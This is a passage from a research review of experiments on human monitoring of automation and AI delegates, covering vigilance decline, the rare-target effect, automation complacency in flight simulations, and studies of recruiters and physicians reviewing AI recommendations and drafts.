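The general-knowledge questions reduced the decline, but the road questions did not. Neither theory predicted this, and Mishler and Chen concluded that disengagement and depletion both contributed to the decline. Their questions were infrequent, so they may have worked partly as short breaks. In earlier experiments, secondary tasks that ran continuously and taxed working memory made the decline worse.

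Other accounts do not assume that the supply of attention shrinks. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one in which the mind wanders by default and the control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time. In another, people continually weigh the task against other things they could be doing, mostly unconsciously. The second account resembles the checking rule k/(dL) with a k that grows during the session, since the tenth minute of reading confirmations is a greater burden than the first if there is something better to do.

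### Hancock's objection

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is partly "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Experimenters choose a dull display, set the pace, forbid people to leave and attach no real consequences to a miss. He argues that the decrement comes from having such a task imposed on people, so we may learn little from it about those who watch something for their own reasons.

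Some findings fit Hancock's objection. People do better when they control the pace of the items. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of mammography, a high-stakes task, in which readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time. But they reject the idea that the decrement exists only in the laboratory, and point to similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance. The wartime radar patrols are perhaps the best evidence against that idea, because the airmen's failures came before the experiments and had real consequences. Still, neither the airmen nor Mackworth's participants chose the length of their watch. Hancock's objection therefore matters a good deal for a delegate's user, who can put the phone down at any time.

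### When there is little to find

The share of targets that people miss also depends on how common the targets are. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects, a rough imitation of luggage screening. The researchers varied only how many images contained a tool. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the other two show what these would mean for 1,000 images.

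| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets per 1,000 images | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

When targets were rare, people missed more than four times as large a share of them, but the total number they missed fell by more than 90%. The prevalence effect is therefore good evidence that people miss a larger share of a delegate's errors when those errors are rare, but no evidence that they miss more errors in total.

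The searchers were also quicker to declare an image empty when targets were rare. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert (2010) later distinguished this tendency to give up sooner from a second one, to demand more evidence before calling something a target. A user checking a grocery order could make either mistake, by stopping at the fourth line of twelve or by seeing "whole milk" and assuming it must be right.

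Vigilance researchers had already found a similar effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks, one of which was occasionally larger than the rest. As the share of rows with a large disk rose from 2% to 36%, people reported more of the large disks but also raised more false alarms, as we would expect if people need less evidence to report a target when targets are common.

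A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. It pays to query a line when the odds that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a miss (M), exceed the cost of a needless query (F). If s is sensitivity and p is the share of lines that are wrong, the best criterion on the scale used above is

s/2 + (1/s) ln[(1 − p)F/(pM)]

With a sensitivity of 3 and equal costs for misses and false alarms, the best criterion is 1.5 when half the lines are wrong, and the user misses 7% of the errors. When one line in a hundred is wrong, the best criterion rises to about 3.0, and the user misses 51%. An ideal observer would therefore show a larger prevalence effect than the one in the experiment. But the two costs are seldom equal for a delegate's user. If a miss costs $40 and a needless query costs $0.25, the best criterion when 1% of lines are wrong is about 1.3, and the user should miss only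 about 5% of the errors. Rarity can therefore justify a high miss rate when false alarms are expensive, but it hardly does when a second look takes half a minute.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) called low prevalence "a stubborn source of errors" in the title of their next paper because several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion had failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. Participants then kept a more suitable criterion when they returned to rare targets without feedback.

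The National Academies cite several older vigilance experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test. Expectations from early experience seem to persist. If this holds for people checking AI delegates, someone whose delegate made many mistakes in its first weeks may stay better at spotting them than someone whose delegate worked well from the start.

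Some misses may be mistakes in responding rather than failures to see the target. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the prevalence effect disappeared. They had apparently got into a rhythm of answering "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that a chance to correct helped much less with harder images, such as those of luggage. An undo button might therefore help a user who taps "confirm" and immediately sees the wrong milk, but not one who never notices it.

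### Screeners and radiologists

The effect also occurs in trained people. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport security officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. Threats appeared in at most 5% of the bags in every block except the fourth, where they appeared in half and the officers received feedback. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the first three. In the fifth, when threats were rare again, they did better than they had at the beginning. This suggests that the fourth block helped, but only one block followed it, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

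The best evidence from real work comes from Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The radiologists in the second session also knew that they were taking part in a study, so the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. But the cancers were identical, and the readers were experts with strong reasons to find them.

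In an earlier experiment, David Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 readers interpret chest images in which the prevalence of abnormalities varied from 2% to 28%, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This seems to contradict the later study, but the two are compatible if rarity mainly makes people stricter about what they call abnormal. The 2003 experiment's measure of accuracy combined performance across all possible criteria, so it would detect readers becoming worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones, but not readers only becoming more reluctant to call images abnormal.

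### Scattered approvals and long queues

Someone who approves three grocery orders a week checks each one in under a minute, so they never keep watch for half an hour. The gap between checks is also far longer than the break that restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. The vigilance decrement should hardly affect such a user, even after years with the same delegate. If they catch fewer errors in the sixth month than in the first, the cause is probably something else.

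Rarity is different, because a rest does not make errors more common. The researchers in the mammography study spread its cases over nine months of ordinary work, and the radiologists still missed many more cancers than in the concentrated session. However, no experiment described above tested people who made a few short checks a week, and the size of the effect could easily differ for them. Errors in a short, legible grocery order should be easier to spot than a tool in a cluttered image. But Wolfe's searchers knew what they were looking for, whereas a delegate's error could be a wrong brand, a wrong date or an item the user already has. In most of the experiments, people also had nothing else to do, while a user may be approving an order in a supermarket queue.

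Time on task matters again when approvals pile up. Suppose a user lets the delegate draft replies all week, then clears 300 of them on Sunday evening at three seconds each. That takes 15 minutes, long enough for about half of the usual decline if the laboratory figures apply. The pace is also close to the one at which Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity, and the user has to compare each draft with their memory of what they meant to say. Errors among the later drafts would then be harder to catch, both because they are rare and because the user has been checking for a while. Splitting the queue over several evenings would help only with the time spent checking in one sitting.

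## Laboratory studies of monitoring reliable automation

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch a pointer. People who use automation usually have other work, and the automation handles most problems without their help. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America recreated these working conditions in the laboratory. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. They described the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency towards automation harms performance.

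### Four gauges and two other jobs

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level. They were also responsible for four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer of one gauge moved away from its normal position, which counted as a malfunction.

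An automatic system detected most of these malfunctions, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the system missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The gauge reset itself after ten seconds even if the participant hadn't responded, so participants who missed a malfunction got no sign that they had.

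Reliability in this experiment meant the share of malfunctions that the automation caught. For one group it stayed constant, at 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the participants and nine of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so the two groups had equally reliable automation on average. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off to imitate a complete breakdown.

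The researchers expected the constant group to do worse. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. By this reasoning, a system that changed every ten minutes should make people less likely to settle on a fixed view.

During practice, when both groups did all three jobs by hand, they detected malfunctions well. The difference between them was not significant in the first ten minutes with automation, but it was significant in each of the eleven ten-minute blocks that followed. The 1993 paper puts the divergence at about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the constant-reliability group stayed at a low level. *The Adaptive Function Allocation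 for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection that includes two papers by Parasuraman's group, reports detection rates of about 32% under constant automation and over 75% under manual control. When the automation broke down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

### Steadiness and reliability

The groups in this experiment differed in how steady their automation's reliability was, and within the constant group the level of reliability made no significant difference to monitoring. People whose system missed seven malfunctions in sixteen monitored it about as badly as people whose system missed two, which surprised the researchers. With so few people in each half of the group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference, but it does not show that a better record led to less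 monitoring.

The weaker system may have received so little attention because its errors were silent. Someone who notices two failures in ten minutes and misses five has no reason to think there were seven. This is a guess, because the researchers do not report asking participants how reliable they thought the system was.

In this experiment, the number of malfunctions that got through depended on how often the automation failed as well as on the share of its failures that people missed. If everyone in the constant group caught 32% of the automation's failures, about 1.4 of 16 malfunctions would go uncaught with the better system and about 4.8 with the worse one. A person who watched the gauges by hand and caught 75% would miss four. An inattentive person would therefore let through fewer malfunctions with the better system than an attentive person with no automation, but slightly more with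 the worse system.

### Why participants missed the gauges

In the second 1993 experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, regardless of whether its reliability was constant or variable.

Boredom can't easily explain these two results. Watching four gauges that rarely need attention is duller than watching them while steering and pumping fuel, so if boredom caused the misses, people should have missed more failures when they had nothing else to do. A rest should also have helped, since the vigilance decrement lifts after a break, but the constant group's detection stayed low from one session to the next.

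A heavy workload can't explain the results by itself either, since the same people had caught most malfunctions without automation while doing the same two other jobs. They monitored poorly only when they had both the other jobs and automation that seemed to be handling the gauges. The most natural explanation is that people with several tasks cut back their attention to the one that seemed to need it least.

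Before the main sessions, the researchers told participants that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks. They also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Part of the fall from 75% to 32% may therefore be due to participants following the instruction to focus on the other tasks. The instruction can't explain the gap between the constant and variable groups, because both received it.

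If attention was scarce, the variable group's better monitoring should have made it worse at the other tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in steering or fuel management, and the variable group was no slower to respond. Perhaps the effect was too small to detect in 24 people. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so people could have caught most of them with short, regular looks at the gauges. Or perhaps the constant group had attention to spare and did not use it. That would partly answer Moray's objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because it would mean people looked too seldom when they could have looked more often without doing worse at their other tasks.

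Boredom may still play a part for some people. A review of complacency research by MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates did a similar set of tasks in two 40-minute sessions. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring proneness to complacency were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at steering. If they had neglected the gauges in order to steer, they should have steered better, so some people seem to pay less attention to every part of a task like this. The students who scored higher for complacency also tended to score higher on a scale of proneness to boredom (a correlation of about 0.6).

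### Better alarms and rarer failures

A later experiment, *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), compared more levels of reliability and recorded where people looked. Sixty-five engineering students spent half an hour on a version of the same flight simulation. This time the automation only raised an alarm, and the student had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. Four groups had alarms of different reliability, and a fifth had no alarm. The table shows how well the students noticed malfunctions that the alarm had missed. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

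| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Alarm failures per 10 minutes | Share of failures the students caught | Failures uncaught per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 0.5 |

Students with better alarms caught a smaller share of the alarm's failures, but they also missed fewer failures in total. The best alarm failed a fifth as often as the worst, and students using it missed about 60% fewer failures. The difference in the share caught was not statistically significant, which isn't surprising given that each group had 13 students and the best alarm failed three times per student. All four alarm groups caught more malfunctions in total than the group without an alarm. The group with the best alarm did best overall, although the alarm groups no longer differed significantly in the last ten minutes.

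The eye-tracking data fit the idea that people move their attention to where they need it. Students with the two best alarms spent a fairly low and steady share of their time looking at the gauges, and more of it on steering. Much like the students with no alarm, those with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more and more over time. This kept up their detection rate, but their steering, which was better than everyone else's at first, lost that advantage.

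Students with good alarms underestimated how reliable the alarms were. On average, those with the 93.75% alarm estimated its reliability at 87%, and those with the 87.5% alarm estimated 80%. Yet they caught only about half of the alarms' failures. A user could likewise know roughly how often a delegate is wrong and still miss many of its mistakes.

This pattern in joint performance is common. Onnasch and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis in which Wickens and Dixon combined 22 studies and found that people and automation together did steadily better as the automation became more reliable. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse than they would have without automation. The calculation for the 1993 experiment agrees with this, since the system that left people slightly worse off caught 56% of malfunctions.

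Other experiments also suggest that people monitor automation less well when it is highly reliable. Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1996 that people monitored a highly reliable system poorly when it failed only once. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training at three levels of reliability and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched a display for failures. In the second, they had to detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. With highly reliable systems, their monitoring also kept getting worse as they gained experience. Bailey and Scerbo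 (2007) later published two similar studies.

That continuing decline is the closest these experiments come to showing review decay. It appears to conflict with Bagheri and Jamieson's analysis of earlier data, in which people's monitoring became more efficient over time, but the two results may be compatible. Bailey found that a harder monitoring task led to worse performance and a steeper decline with experience, so practice may improve monitoring when failures are easy to see and fairly frequent, but not when they are subtle and very rare. No experiment described here tested this directly.

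Bailey also found that trust rose with reliability and that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. This fits the usual explanation that a good record creates trust, which then reduces checking. But the experimenters could change trust only by changing reliability, so the results don't show that trust reduced checking. People who tend to monitor little may notice fewer failures and trust the system more as a result.

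### The difficulty of studying very rare errors

Most of these experiments used automation that failed often, because measuring a detection rate requires each participant to encounter several failures. In the 1993 simulation, a system that caught 99% of malfunctions would have missed one about every hour, and a system that caught 99.9% would have missed one every ten hours. At the lower failure rate, participants would have had to operate the simulated aircraft for days, which few people will do.

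To study rare failures, researchers can stage a single failure and count how many participants notice it. Each participant then supplies only one hit or miss, so if 15 of 20 people notice the failure in one group and 10 of 20 in another, the difference could easily be chance. These experiments can show that people often miss a rare failure, but they need many participants to show how the detection rate changes between, say, 98% and 99.8% reliability.

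These studies did not test automation as reliable as a good AI delegate would be. The best alarm in the 2012 experiment missed one malfunction in 16. If a shopping assistant got one order in 16 wrong, most people would be annoyed enough to check its orders or cancel it.

### Attention, expertise and practice

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* built these results into a general account that traces complacency to competition for attention between automated and manual tasks. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, so they treat the two as overlapping results of the same interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. A complacent person does not look at the gauges, while a person showing automation bias looks at the recommendation but gives too little attention to information that contradicts it.

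This account improves on explanations based on trust alone because it predicts that the same person will monitor the same system well in a quiet hour and badly in a busy one, as the two 1993 experiments suggest. A review by Parasuraman and Riley also lists workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the influences on monitoring.

According to the 2010 review, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove complacency. A study in Morrison's collection compared eight experienced pilots with 12 people who had never flown. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when they did the task by hand and about 55% of those that the automation missed. They caught more than the non-pilots under automation, but their detection rate fell in the same way.

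Eight pilots are a small group, and skill at flying may help only a little with monitoring four gauges on a computer screen. More generally, it is hard to rely on practice because people get little of it when they use automation. Participants whose system caught 14 of 16 malfunctions had only two to find themselves in ten minutes, and if they missed both, they learned nothing from either.

### What brought detection back

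Two changes restored detection, and each gives a clue about why it had fallen. One was the alternation between high and low reliability in the original experiment. The variable group's automation was as reliable on average as the constant group's, so the total number of past successes can't explain the difference in detection. Nor can the number of failures during the low-reliability periods, because half of the constant group had automation that was equally unreliable throughout. The remaining explanation is that the variable group could never settle on one view of the system. This supports Langer's idea, although the researchers measured detection and not what participants believed.

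The other change was a short return to manual work. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 people without flying experience did the usual three jobs in three half-hour sessions. In the first 40 minutes they caught only about 35% of the automation's failures. Some of them then took over the gauges completely for ten minutes. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, they caught about 60% of its failures, while people who had kept the automation throughout caught about 30%. The gap then narrowed, but those who had done the manual work stayed ahead on average. Experienced pilots benefited similarly, and in another experiment a second manual period helped keep detection up for longer. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, also reported that such returns improved monitoring.

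Ten minutes of extra work therefore restored these people's performance, as half an hour of rest had for Mackworth's participants. This suggests that they had stopped attending to the gauges rather than run out of attention, which extra work would be unlikely to restore. It also shows that they could still spot a malfunction.

The result may also reflect how common malfunctions became during the manual period. Participants had to find all 16 themselves, and each correct key press returned the pointer to the centre at once. Short bursts of common targets with immediate feedback also reduced the prevalence effect in Wolfe's search experiments. The manual period may have made people expect malfunctions again, got them into the habit of looking at the gauges, or both. Changing the number of malfunctions in the manual period would help to separate these explanations.

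The improvement partly faded even though the automation's reliability stayed the same. This suggests that another stretch of apparently trouble-free automation gradually weakened whatever effect the manual period had on people's attention.

### How much the automation does

The experiments described so far varied how often the automation was right. Related research varies how much of the job it does, which researchers call the degree of automation. The degree is low for a grocery assistant that lists what is running low, higher for one that proposes an order, and higher still for one that places the order. A highly automated delegate may be unreliable, and a less automated one may be reliable, so findings about reliability do not necessarily apply to the degree of automation, or vice versa.

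In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which several of them published in 2014. More automation went with better performance and less workload while the automation worked, and with worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation also went with poorer situation awareness, meaning people knew less about what the system was doing and what state it was in.

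For each study, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked people's performance with them, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, across 16 studies, and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, across nine. The loss in performance after a breakdown appeared to be greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Delegates are meant to choose actions, so they would be among the systems with the greater loss. However, the evidence for this difference is weak, because it comes from six studies, some of which did not measure performance after a breakdown.

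There are two other reasons for caution: most of the participants were students, and performance after a breakdown meant how well people did the job by hand once the automation had stopped working. This is closer to having to do the shopping because the delegate is out of service than to having to notice that it ordered the wrong milk. The situation-awareness results are more relevant to silent errors, because they include cases in which people overlooked an automation failure or followed wrong advice. Awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 studies, did not change in four and rose in two.

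### The dispute over control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with varying degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

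Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect. The computerised system guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the guidance kept working when a valve in the plant failed. More help from a working system should make a fault elsewhere easier to handle, so the result is compatible with the effect. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to make the guidance disappear or give wrong advice.

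The reply also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Crews had to judge how important readings were at a given moment, which a knowledgeable operator can do without knowing what the readings are. For example, an operator may know that a valve matters but be wrong about whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. When the crews rated how the versions affected them, their answers were consistent with the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

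The objection about the valve seems decisive on the question of unnoticed automation errors. Handling a stuck valve well with good guidance does not show that a crew would notice bad guidance. But the reply does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues agree that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the matter open.

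Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go beyond this one study. In the slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they trace them to four studies in control rooms. In a response to the researcher David Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce from general laws about automation how people will perform in them. On this view, researchers would do better to study each setting and build up principles from there. That is also good advice for studying delegates, whether or not the lumberjack effect holds in power plants.

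### From the gauges to a grocery order

People hand over their shopping to an AI delegate so that they can do something else, so checking its work competes with other demands on their attention, as monitoring did for the participants in the flight simulation. The 1993 experiments suggest that this competition strongly affects how well people monitor automation.

A malfunction on a gauge disappeared after ten seconds, but a confirmation stays in the inbox. The user can leave it until a quiet moment and give it their full attention, as participants did when monitoring was their only task. Those participants did very well, but they had been asked to watch the gauges, whereas a user who puts off reading a confirmation may never come back to it. A user could therefore miss errors because of a low review rate, which these experiments could measure only indirectly, through eye movements.

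An off-centre pointer in the simulation was also a malfunction for everybody, and participants could recognise one after ten minutes of practice. Detecting it mostly meant looking at the gauge. When an AI delegate orders a substitute brand of coffee, that can be an error for one household and a welcome change for another. Users know their own tastes better than any participant knew the simulated engine, but they may need to remember what is in the cupboard or what they agreed with their partner before they can tell that something is wrong.

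The main experiment lasted two hours and contained 192 malfunctions, whereas a household that orders groceries three times a week would need more than a year to place 192 orders. Review of a delegate might weaken over many months if people adjust to automation by counting its successes, or within a few weeks if they form a view of it in their first few encounters, as Langer suggested. These experiments don't show which is right, because in all of them the successes came seconds or minutes apart, and none tracked participants for months.

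## Experiments on approving AI recommendations, drafts and agent actions

In the gauge experiments, catching an error depended mostly on looking in the right place. Someone who approves an AI's recommendation, draft or plan also has to judge whether it is right, so they can look at an error and still approve it. They can also do harm by changing something that was correct.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

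*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a hiring experiment, is the most direct test of whether people check a better AI less. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in maths and could mark every decision right or wrong. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

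One group worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and their instructions told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and after each one the recruiters learned whether they had decided correctly. They got no feedback on the other 32. The results below cover only those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

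| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Decisions correct | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so "falling asleep" is an odd description of what they did. The difference arose because the less accurate AI made people work longer than usual. Recruiters had to click to open each section of an application, and the number of clicks barely differed between the groups, so those with the less accurate AI seem to have spent longer on much the same information.

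It is less clear that the extra time improved their decisions. They were right one percentage point more often than the recruiters with the better AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap looks larger on a second measure, which gives more credit for confident correct answers and deducts more for confident wrong ones. The p-value on that measure was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which characteristics of the recruiters Dell'Acqua adjusted for. He had registered both measures in advance, so he did not pick the favourable one afterwards, but a borderline result on one of two measures is weak evidence.

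### Errors caught and correct advice rejected

The paper does not report how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught, but the table allows a rough estimate. A decision is correct if the recruiter follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If A is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of recommendations that recruiters followed and r is the share of their decisions that were correct, then the share of candidates on whom they followed a wrong recommendation is

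(f − r + 1 − A)/2

For every 100 candidates, recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed about 7 of its 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 of its 85 right ones. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate followed about 1 of its 25 wrong recommendations and rejected about 23 of its 75 right ones.

By this estimate, people caught about half of the better AI's errors and nearly all of the worse one's. That fits the share version of the claim, that people miss a larger share of a more reliable system's errors. However, recruiters who judged only 72% of candidates correctly by themselves are unlikely to have caught 24 of an AI's 25 errors. The published averages include statistical adjustments and may not fit together exactly. If the recruiters had caught 72% of the worse AI's errors, they would have missed seven, the same number as with the better AI. The experiment therefore can't show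 whether the number version is true.

Most of the wrong decisions in both groups came from rejecting good advice. The earlier formula for uncaught errors leaves this out, because it assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose that a user who checks a correct action wrongly changes it with probability g. The share of actions that end up wrong is then

e(1 − cd) + (1 − e)cg

where e is the error rate, c the review rate and d the detection rate, as before. Checking reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if ed is greater than (1 − e)g. If a delegate errs 2% of the time and the user notices 60% of its errors, g has to be below about 1.2%. For the recruiters with the 85% AI it was about 22%, if we count every recommendation as checked, so they did worse than they would have by accepting everything.

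Someone reviewing their own groceries should make this mistake much less often, because what is right depends on what they want. They could still make it, for example by deleting the whole milk their partner had asked for.

### Why a better AI might lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua based his predictions on a model in which a worker either follows the AI or finds out the right answer for certain at a cost C. The AI's signal gives the worker a probability that a candidate is good, and the worker investigates only if that probability is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the worker investigates when the probability is between 10% and 90% and otherwise follows the AI.

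A worker is always right with a useless AI, because they investigate every candidate, and with a perfect AI, even though they never investigate. Between these extremes, the worker sometimes follows a confident recommendation that is wrong, so improving the AI can make decisions worse. Delegate B in the earlier table posed the same danger, because it was good enough that people stopped checking but still made too many errors. The model also implies that people who underestimate an AI make better decisions, since they investigate more.

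Both conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that investigating always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expected the main tension to remain without it. But in his experiment, recruiters without AI were right less often than even the 75%-accurate AI. If someone's judgement is worse than the AI's, investigating helps them only if they can tell which recommendations to doubt.

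Recruiters given the near-perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, almost always wrongly. This AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced and by 17 points among the less experienced. With the AI that was right 75% of the time, the experienced recruiters gained more. Readiness to overrule the AI seems to have helped recruiters when the AI was poor and hurt them when it was excellent.

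### Doubts about the recruiter experiment

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the employer should have left the recruiters out. The 85%-accurate AI made better decisions by itself than with a recruiter in charge, so the recruiters, if anything, intervened too much. This is a good objection to giving people a worse AI to keep them alert. It applies less to personal delegates, because users often know things about their own wishes that no AI could predict from the record.

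Collins also noticed that the two main groups received different descriptions as well as different AIs. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters might have reacted to the adjectives, the percentages or the recommendations themselves. He suspects that the percentages had no effect, and would like to see a replication that mixes the descriptions. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear but thinks the difference in time is more likely to hold up. That seems right, because the evidence for the difference in time is much stronger.

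Popular accounts make the result sound firmer than it is. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but they did about as well or slightly better. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the 2022 working paper.

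The article also repeats the paper's claim that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. Their accuracy rose between the first and second half of the scored applications, but so did the accuracy of recruiters with no AI, from 70.9% to 73.8%. The 75% AI group led the no-AI group by 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

### Doctors and drafted replies

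Unlike a yes-or-no recommendation to interview someone, a drafted message can be partly wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained planted errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four.

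The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67%, they must have edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts and left the error in. In those cases they almost certainly failed to notice the error, because people rarely edit a message without reading any of it. The unedited drafts are harder to interpret, because the physician may have read closely and found nothing wrong, or only skimmed the draft before sending it.

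Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use. Those answers are more reasonable than they seem, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. But an AI that gets 22% of its drafts wrong is too unreliable to count as usually right, so people can evidently miss most of an AI's errors even when it has no long record of success. Every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have missed a larger share if errors had been rarer.

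People can also be good at correcting AI text. According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, human review in one study cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common that reviewers had good reason to expect them. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An AI delegate could easily leave a food allergy out of a drafted reply to an invitation, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

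### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

The physicians reviewed one batch of drafts, and nobody told them partway through that a draft had been wrong. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, but each participant also encountered visible failures, so we can ask whether seeing an agent fail made them check its later work better.

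Each round of three tasks contained one correct solution, one silent defect and one visible failure. The half of participants who got the silent defect before the visible failure fixed 39% of the silent defects, and those who got it afterwards fixed 40%, so seeing the agent fail first made no difference in this comparison.

The apparent rapid decay comes from splitting the second group. People fixed half of the silent defects (12 of 24) right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. (The two parts add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so the published figures disagree by one task.) The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success may be enough to undo the effect.

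However, the rate dropped to 9% among people who had a correct task in between. If that explanation were complete, they should have gone back to about 39%, the rate among people who had not yet met a visible failure in that round. A single success may have made them much more careless than people who had seen no failure. But with only six people in this group, chance is the more likely explanation, since a few weak programmers or hard problems would be enough to produce the low rate.

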